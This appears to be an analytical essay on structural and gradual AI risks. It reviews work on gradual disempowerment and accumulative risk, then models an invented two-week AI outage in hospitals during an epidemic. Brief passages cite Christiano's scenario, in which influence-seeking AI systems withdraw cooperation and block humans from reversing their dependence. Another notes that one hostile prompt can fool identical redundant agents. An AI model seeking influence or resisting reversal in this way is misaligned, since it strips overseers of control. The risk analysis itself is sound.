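*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) assumes less about the AI systems themselves. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over most of this work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

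No one has to plan this. A company replaces staff with AI to keep up with competitors, and a ministry does so to save money. People also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change. Each AI system can follow its instructions throughout, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent this. However, they assume that AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every role.

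"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss of human power. People might stay rich but have little influence over the economy and government. In the worse case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Fixing a problem in one part of society can also cause problems in another. If the government pays people who have lost their wages, they become more dependent on the government at a time when it needs them less.

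Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People form movements, pass laws and refuse products, and these reactions can slow or reverse a trend. Jedlička also thinks the accounts treat technology as if it developed by its own logic, even though people decide what to build and whether to use it.

This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as the natural end of present trends, but it is less fair to say that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance. They ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and they argue that economic power could influence politics and that AI surveillance could weaken protest. Jedlička does not promise a peaceful alternative, since the expectation of powerful AI alone could set off severe social conflict.

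*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken economies, democratic institutions and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Most accounts of existential risk describe a single decisive event instead. Kasirzadeh's account does not rely on AI outperforming people at nearly everything. In its main scenario, as summarised by Jedlička, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build on one another.

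Some of these harms can come from ordinary business decisions, such as replacing workers or collecting too much personal data. Others, such as cyberattacks, are deliberate. The scenario therefore shows how structural and deliberate causes might combine, rather than structural failure alone. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance also applies here. Kasirzadeh does not say where the breaking point lies, so it is hard to tell whether a society is approaching it or coping.

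*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows one such route, from AI taking jobs to people being unable to meet basic needs. It places much of the prevention at the later stages, including making sure that people's needs are met. A benefits office therefore helps prevent the catastrophe. If it depends on the same AI as the companies cutting jobs, an outage could disrupt benefits when more people need them.

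### Sudden failure and slow dependence

During an outage, AI stops and people have to do work they may no longer be able to do, whereas in accounts of gradual loss of control, AI works so well that institutions stop needing people. A long outage would probably make governments less willing to depend on AI, so it is an unlikely way to lose control of AI permanently.

Dependence that builds slowly can still make an outage much worse, because staff lose practice. A two-week outage does more harm in the tenth year than in the first. The supplier may have become more reliable by then, which gives managers another reason to cut the fallback.

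Dependence also makes it harder to turn AI off on purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep the legal right and the technical means to stop a system but have no workable replacement. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI could stop them from reversing the decision. A hospital using today's tools might also lack alternatives, but the AI's ability to resist is a much stronger assumption.

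The second part of *What failure looks like* describes how a gradual dependence on automation could lead to a sudden collapse. Society comes to rely on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts the systems in conditions they were not trained for. Some fail, which makes conditions stranger for the rest, and more fail. Christiano adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

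In Christiano's version, some AI systems seek influence and stop cooperating when they see that a collapse would favour them. Without that intention, a chain of failures in unfamiliar conditions could still cause mass harm. But Christiano's main reason why people could not recover is that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and that reason would no longer apply.

### What attackers gain from the same weaknesses

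A shared supplier lets an attacker reach many institutions through one target, and institutions without a fallback are more likely to pay a ransom. The attacker doesn't have to create either weakness. Attackers can also exploit shared models. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how one hostile prompt, or one unusual case, can make identical agents fail together. When the agents agree, the people supervising them may take this as a successful check.

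If a bank has three copies of one model check each payment, a criminal who can get a fraudulent payment past one copy can probably get it past all three.

An institution can therefore list "loss of the main AI provider" once in its threat model and put both ordinary and hostile causes under it. Many of the defences will be the same, but some will differ:

- After a faulty update, engineers can restore the service as soon as it works. After an attack, they also have to make sure the attacker is gone, which may take much longer.
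- A second provider helps with most faults. It won't help against an attacker who has stolen the passwords for both accounts.
- Sharing a map of suppliers helps other hospitals plan, but it also shows attackers where to look.
- An accident happens at any time, while an attacker may wait for a holiday or an epidemic.

### Two weeks without a main provider

A hypothetical country has 100 hospitals, of which 60 use AI from one provider to assess emergency patients, write notes and manage beds. On an ordinary day each hospital receives 200 emergency patients. It can treat up to 270 a day with AI and 200 without it. During a severe flu epidemic, arrivals rise to 260 a day at each hospital.

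In the third week of the epidemic, a faulty update damages the software that starts and manages the provider's servers, including the emergency copies. The service is down for 14 days. Each of the 60 hospitals now has 60 more patients a day than it can treat, which adds up to 50,400 patients over the two weeks. The other 40 hospitals can each take ten extra patients a day, or 5,600 in total. That leaves 44,800 people without timely care.

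The number of deaths would depend heavily on how sick the patients are and whether staff can find the most urgent cases. The table shows the result if the delay kills 1 or 5 per cent of them. All these figures are invented.

| What each hospital can do without the provider | Patients without timely care | Deaths at 1% | Deaths at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup model recovers half of the lost capacity: 235 a day | 15,400 | 154 | 770 |
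| Staff work by hand as planned: 200 a day | 44,800 | 448 | 2,240 |
| Staff are out of practice: 150 a day | 86,800 | 868 | 4,340 |

With a partly working backup, hundreds of people die at most. If staff are badly out of practice, deaths can reach the thousands. The epidemic matters just as much. In an ordinary fortnight, the other 40 hospitals would have room for nearly all the extra patients, and even with out-of-practice staff only 2,800 patients would go without timely care, compared with 86,800 during the epidemic.

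Some parts of this scenario have happened before, and others have not:

| Step | Barrier that fails | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stops for two weeks | Quick repair | Partial. Italy's ChatGPT ban lasted about four weeks, and some organisations took up to ten days to recover from CrowdStrike's update |
| Sixty hospitals lose their AI together | Variety among suppliers | Yes, for other software. Researchers detected disruption at 759 American hospitals on the day of the CrowdStrike failure |
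| Other AI providers can't take the work | Reserved capacity | Partial. A rush of users overloaded Perplexity in 2024 |
| Staff can't keep up by hand | Enough trained people | No direct evidence for hospitals that have stopped working without AI |
| Other hospitals fill up | Spare beds and staff | Yes. Epidemics have done this without an AI failure |
| Delayed patients get sicker and stay longer | Treating urgent cases first | No known case caused by an AI outage |
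| Officials can't coordinate staff and beds | Independent records and communications | No known case caused by an AI outage |
| The health system never recovers | Surviving staff, other suppliers and government | None |

The first step is weaker than it may look, because a technical fault that disables a whole AI provider for two weeks would be new. Italy's ban was a government order, and the slowest repairs after CrowdStrike's update were on customers' own computers.

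A long outage and an epidemic would rarely coincide by chance. If a provider failed for two weeks once in 20 years, and an eight-week epidemic came once in ten years, the two would overlap about once in 1,000 years. But an epidemic may make a long outage more likely, because worried people would ask chatbots about their symptoms, hospitals would send more requests, and sick engineers would be slower to make repairs. If it made a long outage ten times as likely, the overlap would happen about once a century. An attacker could also deliberately cause an outage during an epidemic.

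The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. After an outage of two weeks, or even two months, the country would still have doctors, buildings and a government, and other companies could supply AI. Thousands of deaths would be a terrible loss, but they would not take away people's ability to rebuild the system or rely less on AI next time. A longer outage doesn't by itself explain why they would lose that ability.

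### Severity and priority

Some writers define an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, as the philosopher Toby Ord does in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes. That definition excludes slow losses, whatever the evidence for them. Permanently losing control over 50 years would be as bad as losing it in a day. People would have more chances to stop the slower loss, though, which is a good reason to think it less likely.

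Severity alone can justify spending heavily to guard against rare attacks. If an outage during an epidemic kills 450 people once a century, it causes 4.5 deaths a year on average. An attack that kills a million people once in 10,000 years causes 100. Averages are even harder to use for outcomes that humanity could never recover from, because nobody could learn from the first mistake. Grey and Segerie note that some researchers therefore prioritize preventing such outcomes, even unlikely ones.

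But a budget should also depend on how much the money can reduce each risk. If $10 million for backups would halve the deaths from outages, it would save 2.25 lives a year on average. If the same sum reduced the risk of the attack by 1 per cent, it would save one. A national government may be able to reduce both risks substantially. A hospital can do very little to prevent a worldwide attack, but it can train its staff and test a second provider, and it would need the training and the second provider if someone attacked the first.
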